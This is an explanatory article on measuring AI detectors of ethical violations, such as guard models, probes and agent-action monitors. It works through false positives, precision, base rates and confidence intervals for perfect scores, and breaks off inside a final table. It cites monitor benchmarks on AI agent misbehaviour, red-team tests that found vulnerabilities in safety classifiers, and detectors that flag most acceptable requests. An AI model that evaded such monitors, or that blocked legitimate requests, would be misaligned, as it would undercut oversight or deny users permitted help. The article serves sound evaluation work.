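# How to evaluate AI detectors of ethical violations: detection rate, false positives and the cost of blocking acceptable requests

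## What does an ethical-violation detector do, and how can it be wrong?

An ethical-violation detector checks whether text, or an action by an AI system, breaks a policy on harmful or unethical conduct. Companies that run chatbots use detectors to catch, for example, requests for help with a chemical weapon. Researchers also test detectors of scientific misconduct, unethical counselling, and cheating by AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running code or operating other software).

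A violation is anything that breaks the policy. Evaluators treat violations as the positive class, as in a positive medical test. Requests that the policy allows are acceptable and form the negative class, even if their wording is alarming. For example, a nurse may have a good reason to ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal. A detector flags an item when it classifies it as a violation.

A detector can fail by missing a violation or by flagging something acceptable, which is called a false positive or false alarm. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that a miss lets the risk through, while false alarms trigger needless interventions or overwhelm the people who review them. They tested 22 language models as detectors on 3,010 paired examples of misbehaviour and benign conduct. Across most of the models, a lower rate of one error went with a higher rate of the other.

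### What a detector judges

A detector's simplest task is to judge the user's prompt before the chatbot answers. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a detector from Meta that does this when it receives only a prompt. When it also receives the chatbot's answer, it judges the answer in the context of the prompt. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with codes from a list of 14 hazard categories. A companion page, *WildGuard*, describes a detector from the Allen Institute for AI with three outputs: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

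An answer can look harmless until one sees the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) replaced separate classifiers for prompts and answers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer against the prompt while the chatbot is still producing it. Human testers trying to get past both systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old pair and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new classifier, or about 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand. The new rate is about half the old one, but a count of two is too small to make that ratio reliable. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

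For an agent, the item being checked is usually a trajectory, which is the record of the steps the agent took. Yang and colleagues include trajectories both with and without the model's written reasoning.

A detector's error rates also depend on whether the item being judged is a single message or a whole conversation. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures of chatbots in use, counts an unsafe conversation as flagged if the filter flags any message in it. Under the same rule, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable messages would have a 40% chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable ten-message conversation if its errors were independent. Errors are rarely independent, so 40% is only a rough guide.

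### Who does the judging

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to act as a detector. In the traditional method, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers train the model on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a policy. The model is never given the policy text and has to infer the rule from the labels, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

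The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model the written policy and the item, and ask whether the item violates the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard combines the two approaches. OpenAI trained it for classification, but the developer supplies the policy at the time of use, which makes the policy easy to revise. OpenAI acknowledges two drawbacks. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better, and reasoning through a policy takes computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

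A probe costs much less to run. It is a small classifier that takes as input the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes while processing a request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

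Developers can also chain detectors. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, fewer than 10% of all cases, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

### What happens after a flag

When the detector flags a request, the system may refuse it, send it to a less capable model (a fallback), or pass it to a human reviewer. A flag can also simply trigger a second, more careful check. Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system in which the first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the second. That rate would be unacceptable if every flag led to a refusal, but here the user of a wrongly flagged request notices nothing unless the second stage also flags the request. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic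 when they ran it silently.

A false-positive rate means little unless one knows what happens after a flag. Evaluators may also have to decide what counts as a flag. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, does not count a case as flagged when the service only records the message and asks no one to act. Counting those cases could raise the figures for both violations caught and false alarms, but could not lower either, even though the service's output would be the same.

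### A flag is different from a refusal

Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests. When a chatbot has a detector in front of it, either one could have blocked a given request. *ConceptGuard* (2025) handles this well by reporting what share of unsafe prompts and what share of safe prompts the detector blocks, and the same two shares for the model's own refusals.

Other studies separate refusals from detector verdicts less strictly. In one of the tests in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025), GPT-4 sometimes refused a query instead of classifying it. The researchers scored these refusals in two ways, once as a correct verdict of "unsafe" and once as an error. *GLiGuard* (2026), which classifies answers as well as prompts, labels an answer "safe" if it is a refusal. Both treatments are defensible, because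 the first concerns the prompt and the second concerns the answer. A reader who assumes that "the model refused" means the same as "the detector flagged" will misread at least one of them.

A detector adds little when it flags harmful requests that the main model would refuse anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) sampled the main model's replies to 647 harmful requests to find out which ones it would answer. In the version of the set that the model answered most often, it answered 340 and refused 307. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones, a ratio of 6.4. The lowest ratio among the four guard models was 1.1. Llama Guard 3's overall detection rate on this set would be 15%, but most of the requests it caught were ones the main model would refuse anyway.

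Evaluators can also score a model's own refusals as a detector. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, did this for 15 models, adjusting each probe-like detector to flag exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. Detectors that used the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for refusal. But this gain followed the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals in unusual words that the automatic count had missed.

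### From a score to a decision

Many detectors first produce a score, a number that is higher for items more like a violation. A threshold turns the score into a decision. If $s(x)$ is the score of item $x$ and $\tau$ (tau) is the threshold, the rule is

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau.$$

A detector flags a request that scores 0.7 if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so false alarms can't increase and misses can't decrease. Lowering it does the reverse. A detector that produces scores therefore has a different pair of possible error rates for each threshold, and where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

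Some detectors return only a verdict. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that several commercial services, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, do not expose a score. Researchers with access to the model can sometimes calculate one themselves. Mishra and colleagues did this for Llama Guard 3 by taking the difference between the log probabilities it assigned to the words "unsafe" and "safe".

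A detector that gives only a verdict still trades one error against the other, but the trade-off is harder to see. When a general-purpose model does the judging, the wording of its instructions can shift the balance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a test of four versions of such instructions on the same 10,054 prompts. The least sensitive version caught 11% of attacks and flagged 1.4% of benign prompts, while the most sensitive caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. The paper also reports results for two ready-made detectors. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts, while ProtectAI's had a false positive rate of only 4.2% but caught none of the directly harmful requests.

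### The two-by-two table

Suppose that an evaluator has 1,000 requests with known labels, 100 of them violations and 900 acceptable. At its chosen threshold the detector flags 90 of the violations and 45 of the acceptable requests. Every request falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
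| Acceptable requests | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts. They differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Measure | Formula | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, sensitivity, true-positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 100 violations | 90% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 100 violations | 10% |
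| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 900 acceptable requests | 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 135 flagged requests | 66.7% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 1,000 requests | 94.5% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 235, a weighted count | 76.6% |

The detection rate is the share of violations that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable requests that it flags. This is different from the share of flags that are wrong, though people often confuse the two. Here the false-positive rate is 5%, but 45 of the 135 flags, a third, are mistakes. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and it falls as violations become rarer even if the detector stays the same.

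Precision and the detection rate also require different evidence. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a study of how a social network labels harmful posts, measured precision on a sample of posts that the service had flagged and the detection rate on a random sample of all posts. Precision was 0.837 and the detection rate was 0.222. The flagged posts alone would have made the service look accurate, without showing that it missed more than three-quarters of the harmful posts.

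Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) explains that when most records are harmless, correct decisions on them keep accuracy high even if the detector misses many risks.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, an average that stays low if either is low. F1 ignores true negatives, as *RePolicy* (2026) points out. If the example included another 8,100 acceptable requests and none of them were flagged, the false-positive rate would drop from 5% to 0.5%, but F1 would stay at 76.6%.

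*When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (2025) tested whether language models could tell ethical from unethical uses of motivational interviewing, a counselling method for helping people change their behaviour. GPT-4 flagged 5 of the 88 unethical items and 15 of the 62 ethical ones. With a prompt that added ethical guidance, it flagged 49 of the unethical items and 43 of the ethical ones. Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 45.3% and the detection rate from 5.7% to 55.7%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 24.2% to 69.4%. With either prompt, the model flagged a larger share of the ethical items than of the unethical ones.

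### What "detection accuracy" means in print

A paper could report the accuracy of the detector in the worked example as 94.5%, 90% or 95%, and there is precedent for each figure.

The first meaning of "accuracy" is the one in the table, the share of all decisions that are right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses it as the main measure for ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The second is the detection rate. Mishra and colleagues use "detection accuracy" for the share of harmful prompts caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. The third is the share of acceptable requests that pass, or 100% minus the false-positive rate. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.98 on benign prompts, which means the safeguard wrongly flagged 2% of them.

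The meaning of "accuracy" can change even within a table. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), the detector Latent Guard has a "classification accuracy" of 59.3% on harmful requests that a Llama 3 model had accepted and 78.5% on harmless requests that the model had refused. The first figure is a detection rate, while the second implies a false-positive rate of 21.5%.

OpenAI gives gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counts an item as accurate only if the model matches the correct label under every one, a stricter test than any of the above. Kramár and colleagues judge their classifiers by a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic.

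Reporting separate figures for violations and acceptable cases avoids most of this problem. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) gave language models cases of research misconduct, each paired with a similar case of proper conduct. The models correctly classified 71.9% of the misconduct cases but only 41.6% of the proper ones, and they often mistook legitimate robustness checks and openly reported data exclusions for misconduct.

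## What does a detection accuracy of 1.0 show?

What a score of 1.0 shows depends on which of the three meanings of "accuracy" is used. If it is a detection rate, the detector flagged every violation in the test, but it may also have flagged every acceptable request. If it is the share of acceptable requests that passed, the detector may have missed every violation. Only a plain accuracy of exactly 1.0 means the detector made neither kind of error, and this holds only for the items in the test.

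A reported accuracy of 1.0 may be rounded, so the detector may still have made errors. Suppose one item in a thousand is a violation. A detector that never flags anything is right about the other 999, so its accuracy is 0.999, which rounds to 1.00 at two decimal places.

### Flagging everything and flagging nothing

A detector that flags every item and a detector that flags none are useful baselines, because neither looks at the content. Their scores depend only on the base rate π, the share of violations among the items. When a detector flags everything, true positives make up a share π of the items, false positives make up 1 − π, and there are no false negatives. Its F1 is therefore

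$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{2\pi + (1-\pi)} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

| Measure | Flags everything | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 1 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | π | 1 − π |
| F1 | 2π / (1 + π) | 0 |

A detector that flags every item has a detection rate of 1.0. If half the items are violations, its F1 is 0.667, which looks like partial success. If one item in a thousand is a violation, its accuracy is 0.1%.

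Published detectors don't always beat these baselines. In the counselling test in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, 88 of the 150 items were unethical, so flagging everything would have been 58.7% accurate. With the plain prompt, all five models scored lower than that, from 29.3% to 56.0%. GPT-4o flagged 7 of the 88 unethical items and 4 of the 62 ethical ones. Its accuracy was 43.3%, two percentage points above the 41.3% for flagging nothing. With ethical guidance in the prompt, it flagged 61 unethical items and 2 ethical ones, and its accuracy rose to 80.7%. These models are old, but the baseline for flagging everything can be calculated from any table that gives the number of violations, by dividing that number by the total number of items.

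In a test set with equal numbers of violations and acceptable items, both baselines are 50% accurate. The misconduct and proper-conduct scores in *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* average 56.8%. If its test set has as many misconduct cases as proper-conduct cases, that is only 6.8 points better than flagging every case.

### How to spot these detectors in a published table

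PolicyGuardBench tests whether a detector can tell when a web agent has broken a stated policy, for example by clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) built it from 59,997 pairs, each with a policy and an agent's trajectory, in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*. The trajectory violates the policy in 25,435 of the pairs, so π, the share of violations, is 0.4239. A detector that flagged every pair would have an accuracy of 0.4239 and an F1 of 0.5954, while one that flagged none would have an accuracy of 0.5761 and an F1 of 0.

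Wen and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, but those two figures and the base rate are enough to recover the error rates. Write *A* for accuracy and *TP* for true positives as a share of all items. False positives and false negatives together make up 1 − *A* of the items, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + (1-A)}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad TP = \frac{F_1(1-A)}{2(1-F_1)}.$$

Dividing *TP* by π gives the detection rate. The remaining violations are misses, and all other errors are false positives. The original Llama Guard has an accuracy of 0.4256 and an F1 of 0.5957, which gives a *TP* of 0.4232. Since π is 0.4239, it detected nearly all the violations.

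| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Implied detection rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything (baseline) | 0.4239 | 0.5954 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.4239 | 0.5954 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.4246 | 0.5952 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Llama Guard | 0.4256 | 0.5957 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Flags nothing (baseline) | 0.5761 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.5753 | 0.0016 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
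| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.5735 | 0.3317 | 25% | 19% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 0.9014 | 0.8759 | 82% | 4% |

The last two columns are inferred from the published figures, assuming that the scored items had the same share of violations as the whole benchmark. Wen and colleagues' remarks fit these inferred values well. They call the Llama Guard outputs "highly skewed", with nearly all inputs labelled safe or nearly all labelled unsafe, and they find that most errors of PolicyGuard-4B, the detector they trained for this task, are missed violations.

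Another check doesn't need the base rate. If F1 equals 2*A* / (1 + *A*), the detector had no true negatives, so it never let an acceptable item through. Llama Guard 4's scores satisfy this equation to four decimal places.

Llama Guard caught 99.8% of the policy violations in this table, but that figure is useless on its own because the model flagged almost everything. Ranking by any other single column doesn't help much either. Llama Guard 2 beats Llama Guard by 15 points on accuracy, although it caught fewer than one violation in a thousand. Llama Guard beats ShieldGemma 2B on F1, despite flagging so indiscriminately. These results don't mean the guard models are bad at their intended job, since their developers trained them to recognise harmful content and most of these policies concern ordinary clicks and forms.

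### A perfect detection rate with 98.4% false alarms

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports both error rates directly, whereas the PolicyGuardBench rates have to be calculated. The paper compares detectors that check an AI agent's actions, such as shell commands and database queries, before they run. Its larger test has 630 scenarios, of which Yang labelled 344 as dangerous enough to block, 188 as safe and 98 as deserving a warning. A miss is a dangerous action that the detector allowed, with or without a warning. A false positive is a safe action to which the detector gave any verdict other than "allow".

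| Detector | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged | Accuracy over all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, one configuration | 0.0% | 98.4% | 55.1% |
| List of 50 text patterns | 85.2% | 0.0% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a short safety prompt | 1.7% | 3.2% | 85.1% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 6.4% | 2.1% | 95.4% |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 as second judge | 0.3% | 4.8% | 90.5% |

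NeMo Guardrails is Nvidia's framework for adding checks to a language model. In this configuration it detected all 344 dangerous actions, a detection rate of 1.0, but let through only 3 of the 188 safe ones. It was right about 347 of the 630 actions, 3 more than if it had blocked every action (344, or 54.6%). The list of text patterns had no false positives but missed 293 of the 344 dangerous actions.

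Yang attributes the false alarms to a design meant for chatbots, where an occasional needless refusal does little harm, rather than to bad tuning. The comparison can't confirm this, because DeepSeek-V3 also made the judgements inside the NeMo configuration, but with a different custom prompt. The same model flagged 98.4% of safe actions in one set-up and 3.2% in the other, so the prompt may matter as much as the framework. The result applies to one configuration and shouldn't count against the product in general.

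### How much does a perfect score on a small test prove?

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate may get a perfect detection rate by chance if the test contains a small number of violations. Suppose its true detection rate on violations of that kind is *p*. If the items are independent, the chance that it flags all *n* violations in the test is $p^n$. A detector that catches 90% of violations will catch 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time.

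The exact 95% confidence interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out values of *p* that would make the observed result too unlikely. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end. Its lower bound $p_L$ is therefore the rate at which a perfect score would happen 2.5% of the time:

$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.025, \qquad p_L = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

| Violations flagged | Lower bound on the detection rate |
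|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 47.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2% |
| 100 of 100 | 96.4% |
| 368 of 368 | 99.0% |

The smallest rows come from a real evaluation in *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a university assistant for questions about academic policy. The paper reports that the assistant's guardrail correctly refused 100% of unsafe course recommendations (5 of 5 queries) and 100% of requests for personal information (3 of 3). It prints the counts beside the percentages, so readers can see how few queries the percentages are based on. Across all the violations scored, the guardrail caught 12 of 14.

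The formula is valid only if the test items are independent of each other and new to the detector. If 100 violations are rewordings of the same 10 requests, the effective sample may be closer to 10, and a score of 10 out of 10 has a lower bound of only 69%. AgentTrust scored 100% on batches of 30 and 100 scenarios, for which the formula gives lower bounds of 88.4% and 96.4%. Neither bound applies, because Yang added rules after seeing which scenarios the system missed and then kept those scenarios in the test. Yang discloses this and doesn't present the result as performance on unseen cases.

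### Zero false positives and the rule of three

A claim of no false positives needs the same treatment. If the true false-positive rate is *q*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* acceptable requests is $(1-q)^n$. Here the usual bound is one-sided, because only the worst plausible rate matters, so the whole 5% goes at one end:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a detector with no false positives in n acceptable requests could still have a false positive rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 200 acceptable requests, the upper limit is about 1.5%, or 15,000 wrong flags per million acceptable requests. A two-sided 95% interval replaces the 3 with about 3.7.

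*BACGUARD* (2026), a paper on blocking unauthorised access to web applications, is a good example of how to report zero false positives. Its detector blocked none of 1,732 benign requests, and next to that count the paper gives an upper bound of 0.22%, or 2,200 per million. The rule of three gives 0.17%, and using a two-sided interval would account for about that difference. However, the requests came from a traffic generator, so the bound applies only to similar traffic. In a separate test with a real browser, the researchers found parts of the applications that their synthetic data had left out.

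A near-perfect score should also be reported with a confidence interval. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a guard model wrongly flagged 1 of 238 benign items (0.42%) and missed 6 of 369 violations (1.63%). The exact two-sided upper bounds are 2.3% for false positives and 3.5% for misses. At the measured rate, the model would wrongly flag about 4,200 of every million acceptable requests, but the data are compatible with as many as 23,000. Even that upper bound is far below the rate for the general-purpose model in the same comparison, which flagged 85 of the 238 benign items.

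### Reading published perfect scores

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports a detection accuracy of 100% for teams of AI agents. Each team had five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reviewed a software specification with three planted errors: a security flaw, a logical contradiction and an ethical problem. The ethical problem was that the product monitored employees by default and hid the opt-out deep in its settings. The 100% means that the team found at least one of the three errors in each of the 125 trials.

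A team that found only the security flaw would therefore count as a success, so this 100% isn't a detection rate for the ethical issue. The lower bound for 125 of 125 is 97.1%, but every trial used the same specification, so the bound applies only to similar teams reviewing that document again. The test contains only one ethical problem, and it was an easy one, since all three people in a pretest noticed at least part of it without a hint. Fukui also ran 60 trials with a clean specification, which is the right way to look for false alarms. Even with a perfect result on those, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

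Fukui's pilot runs show that a detection rate can change a lot for reasons a confidence interval doesn't account for. Llama 3.3 70B found the ethical issue in 8 of 9 runs in the first round, 5 of 8 in the second and 1 of 9 in the third. A report based on the first round alone would have given a detection rate of 89%. The confidence intervals for the first and third rounds don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

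Some perfect scores follow from how the researchers defined the score. De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a filter for messages meant to persuade a group of AI agents to cooperate. Integrity was 1.000 with the filter and 0.000 without any constraints. Each candidate message plan has a label that describes its claims as factual, exaggerated or misleading. The filter rejects any plan labelled exaggerated or misleading, and a plan labelled factual gets an integrity score of 1.0, so every plan that passes the filter must score 1.0. The experiment doesn't test the hard part of detecting deception, which is recognising a misleading message that arrives with the wrong label.

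Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, report 100% compliance with a list of ethical guidelines. One language model answers a prompt, a second judges the answer, and a third rewrites it until the judge accepts it. The researchers let this loop run without a limit, in one case for 144 rounds. Every final answer had therefore passed by definition, and there were no independent labels to check the judge against. The number of violations recorded clearly depended on the judge. On the same 262 prompts, GPT-4o mini recorded 1,763 violations and Claude Haiku 4.5 recorded 445, in configurations that were otherwise identical and both ended at 100% compliance.

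A detection accuracy of 1.0 can also be correct but hold only for some kinds of prompt. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu et al., 2026) presents a detector that compares prompts with stored examples of known attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training. It caught 100% of the prompts in two families with fixed wording and 87.5% of those in a more varied set. PromptGuard, a small classifier in the same comparison, also caught 100% of the fixed-wording prompts, and would look perfect in a report that gave only those results. It caught 43.8% of the prompts in the varied set and 0% of those in two other families.

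For comparison, *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) checked a judge of ethical failures in mental-health conversations against two experts on 100 conversations. The judge's accuracy was 87.0%, with 90.6% precision and an 89.2% detection rate. Only one set of counts fits those figures: 58 violations caught, 7 missed, 6 acceptable conversations wrongly flagged and 29 correctly passed. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate, but these counts put it at 6 of 35, or 17%. The experts agreed on 92% of the conversations before discussing their differences. When experts disagree that often, a detector's perfect match with the final labels is a reason to ask how the researchers chose the cases and the labels.

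### What a 1.0 can legitimately show

A perfect score is good evidence that software applies an exactly specified rule. If the rule covers a finite list of cases and the test includes all of them, there is no sampling error. The integrity score of de Curtò and colleagues is best read as confirmation that the filter rejects the labels it is supposed to reject.

Evaluators can also use a 1.0 as an entry requirement, dropping detectors that miss obvious violations before giving the rest a harder test. Fukui planned to treat consistent detection of the planted ethical issue as confirmation of basic reading comprehension, and the result deserves about that much weight.

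Claims about violations outside the test require more test violations than most evaluations have. A detector must flag all of 368 independent violations to put the lower bound on its detection rate at 99%, and all of about 3,700 to put it at 99.9%. One miss among the 368 lowers the bound to 98.5%. A hypothetical detector that flags all 400 violations and none of the 3,000 acceptable requests in a test would support a strong claim. For items like those in the test, its detection rate would be at least 99.1% and its false-positive rate at most 0.1%, each with 95% confidence. This holds only if the labels are right and nobody used the test items to build or adjust the detector.

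## How does the base rate change what a flag means?

If the base rate π is one violation per thousand requests, about half of a detector's flags are wrong even with a detection rate of 99.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because violations and acceptable requests each produce about one flag per thousand requests. Precision, the share of flags that are right, therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the detection and false-positive rates.

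### From error rates to precision

Violations make up a share π of all requests, and the detector flags a share TPR (the true-positive rate, or detection rate) of them. Correct flags are therefore π·TPR of all requests. Acceptable requests make up the other 1 − π, and the detector flags a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot TPR}{\pi \cdot TPR + (1-\pi)\cdot FPR}.$$

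This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A flag changes the probability that a request is a violation from π to the precision.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 0.1% of which are violations, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
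| Acceptable requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%. More than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though the detector correctly classifies 95% of violations and 99% of acceptable requests. A flag raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 8.7%, which makes it evidence of a violation but far from proof.

A better detection rate would barely improve precision. If the detector caught all 1,000 violations, precision would rise only to 9.1%, because the 9,990 false flags would remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags and raise precision to about 90%.

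On a balanced test set of 500,000 violations and 500,000 acceptable requests, the original detector would produce 475,000 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, for a precision of 99%. A developer who published that figure would have calculated it correctly, but it applies to traffic in which half of the requests are violations.

| Base rate | Precision with FPR of 1% | Precision with FPR of 0.01% |
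|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 8% | 89.2% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 90.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 48.7% |

When violations are rare and the base rate falls tenfold, the false-positive rate must also fall roughly tenfold to keep precision about the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of interactions are attacks and the defence lets 99% of benign interactions through, its precision is 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, it has to let 99.9% of benign interactions through to reach a similar precision of 47.4%.

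*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), citing a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier, notes that precision depends on the base rate but common measures that summarize the ROC curve do not. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and neither rate depends on the base rate.

The low base rate also means that nearly all unflagged requests would be acceptable even without a working detector. In the million-request example, 99.995% of unflagged requests are acceptable, but the figure would still be 99.9% if the detector never flagged anything. A high percentage is therefore almost no evidence that the detector works.

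### The same problem in intrusion detection

The classic statement of this problem comes from computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that looks for computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

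Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

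These figures are assumptions about an imaginary network. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. If people who review flagged chatbot conversations react the same way, low precision will eventually cause misses too, because reviewers will dismiss correct flags along with wrong ones.

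### How selective does a flag have to be?

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{TPR}{FPR}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a violation than an acceptable request. It is 95 in the worked example. With a base rate of 0.1%, the odds that a request is a violation are 1 to 999 before a flag. Multiplying by 95 gives odds of 95 to 999 after the flag, which is again a precision of 8.7%.

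For a flag to be right at least half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π) / π, where π is the base rate. This minimum is 11.5 at a base rate of 8%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. A precision of 90% requires a ratio nine times as high. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives this bound for tools that predict violent re-arrest and points out that it applies to any classifier, including human judgement. The paper estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, in Broward County, where the base rate was 17.3%. The bound there is 4.8, so slightly more than half of the tool's high-risk flags would be wrong, even though the outcome isn't especially rare.

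The likelihood ratio can also change which of two detectors looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several detectors (an ensemble). If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply that the ensemble's detection rate was only about 6% higher in relative terms. On a balanced set, the difference in precision would look small, at 99% and 94%.

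Raising the base rate that ordinary detectors face increases their precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only the decisions where an attacker has most to gain. A cascade does something similar by passing only flagged requests to a second detector. In the million-request example, 8.7% of the 10,940 flagged requests are violations. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, it will flag about 903 violations and 100 acceptable requests. Precision rises to 90%, while the overall detection rate falls from 95% to 90%. In practice the gain will be smaller, since both detectors are likely to wrongly flag the same requests, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

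### Correcting a score for the base rate

The same adjustment applies to a detector that gives a probability for each item. Suppose a detector is calibrated on balanced data, so that 99% of test items scored 0.99 are violations. In real traffic, far fewer than 99% of items with that score will be violations.

On balanced data the odds before seeing an item are 1 to 1. The odds implied by the score therefore come entirely from the content of the item, and multiplying them by the odds of a violation in real traffic gives the corrected odds:

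$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where *s* is the original score and *s′* the corrected one. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99. If the base rate is 0.1%, the corrected odds are 99 × 1/999, or about 0.099, and the corrected probability is 9%.

| Score on balanced data | At a base rate of 8% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
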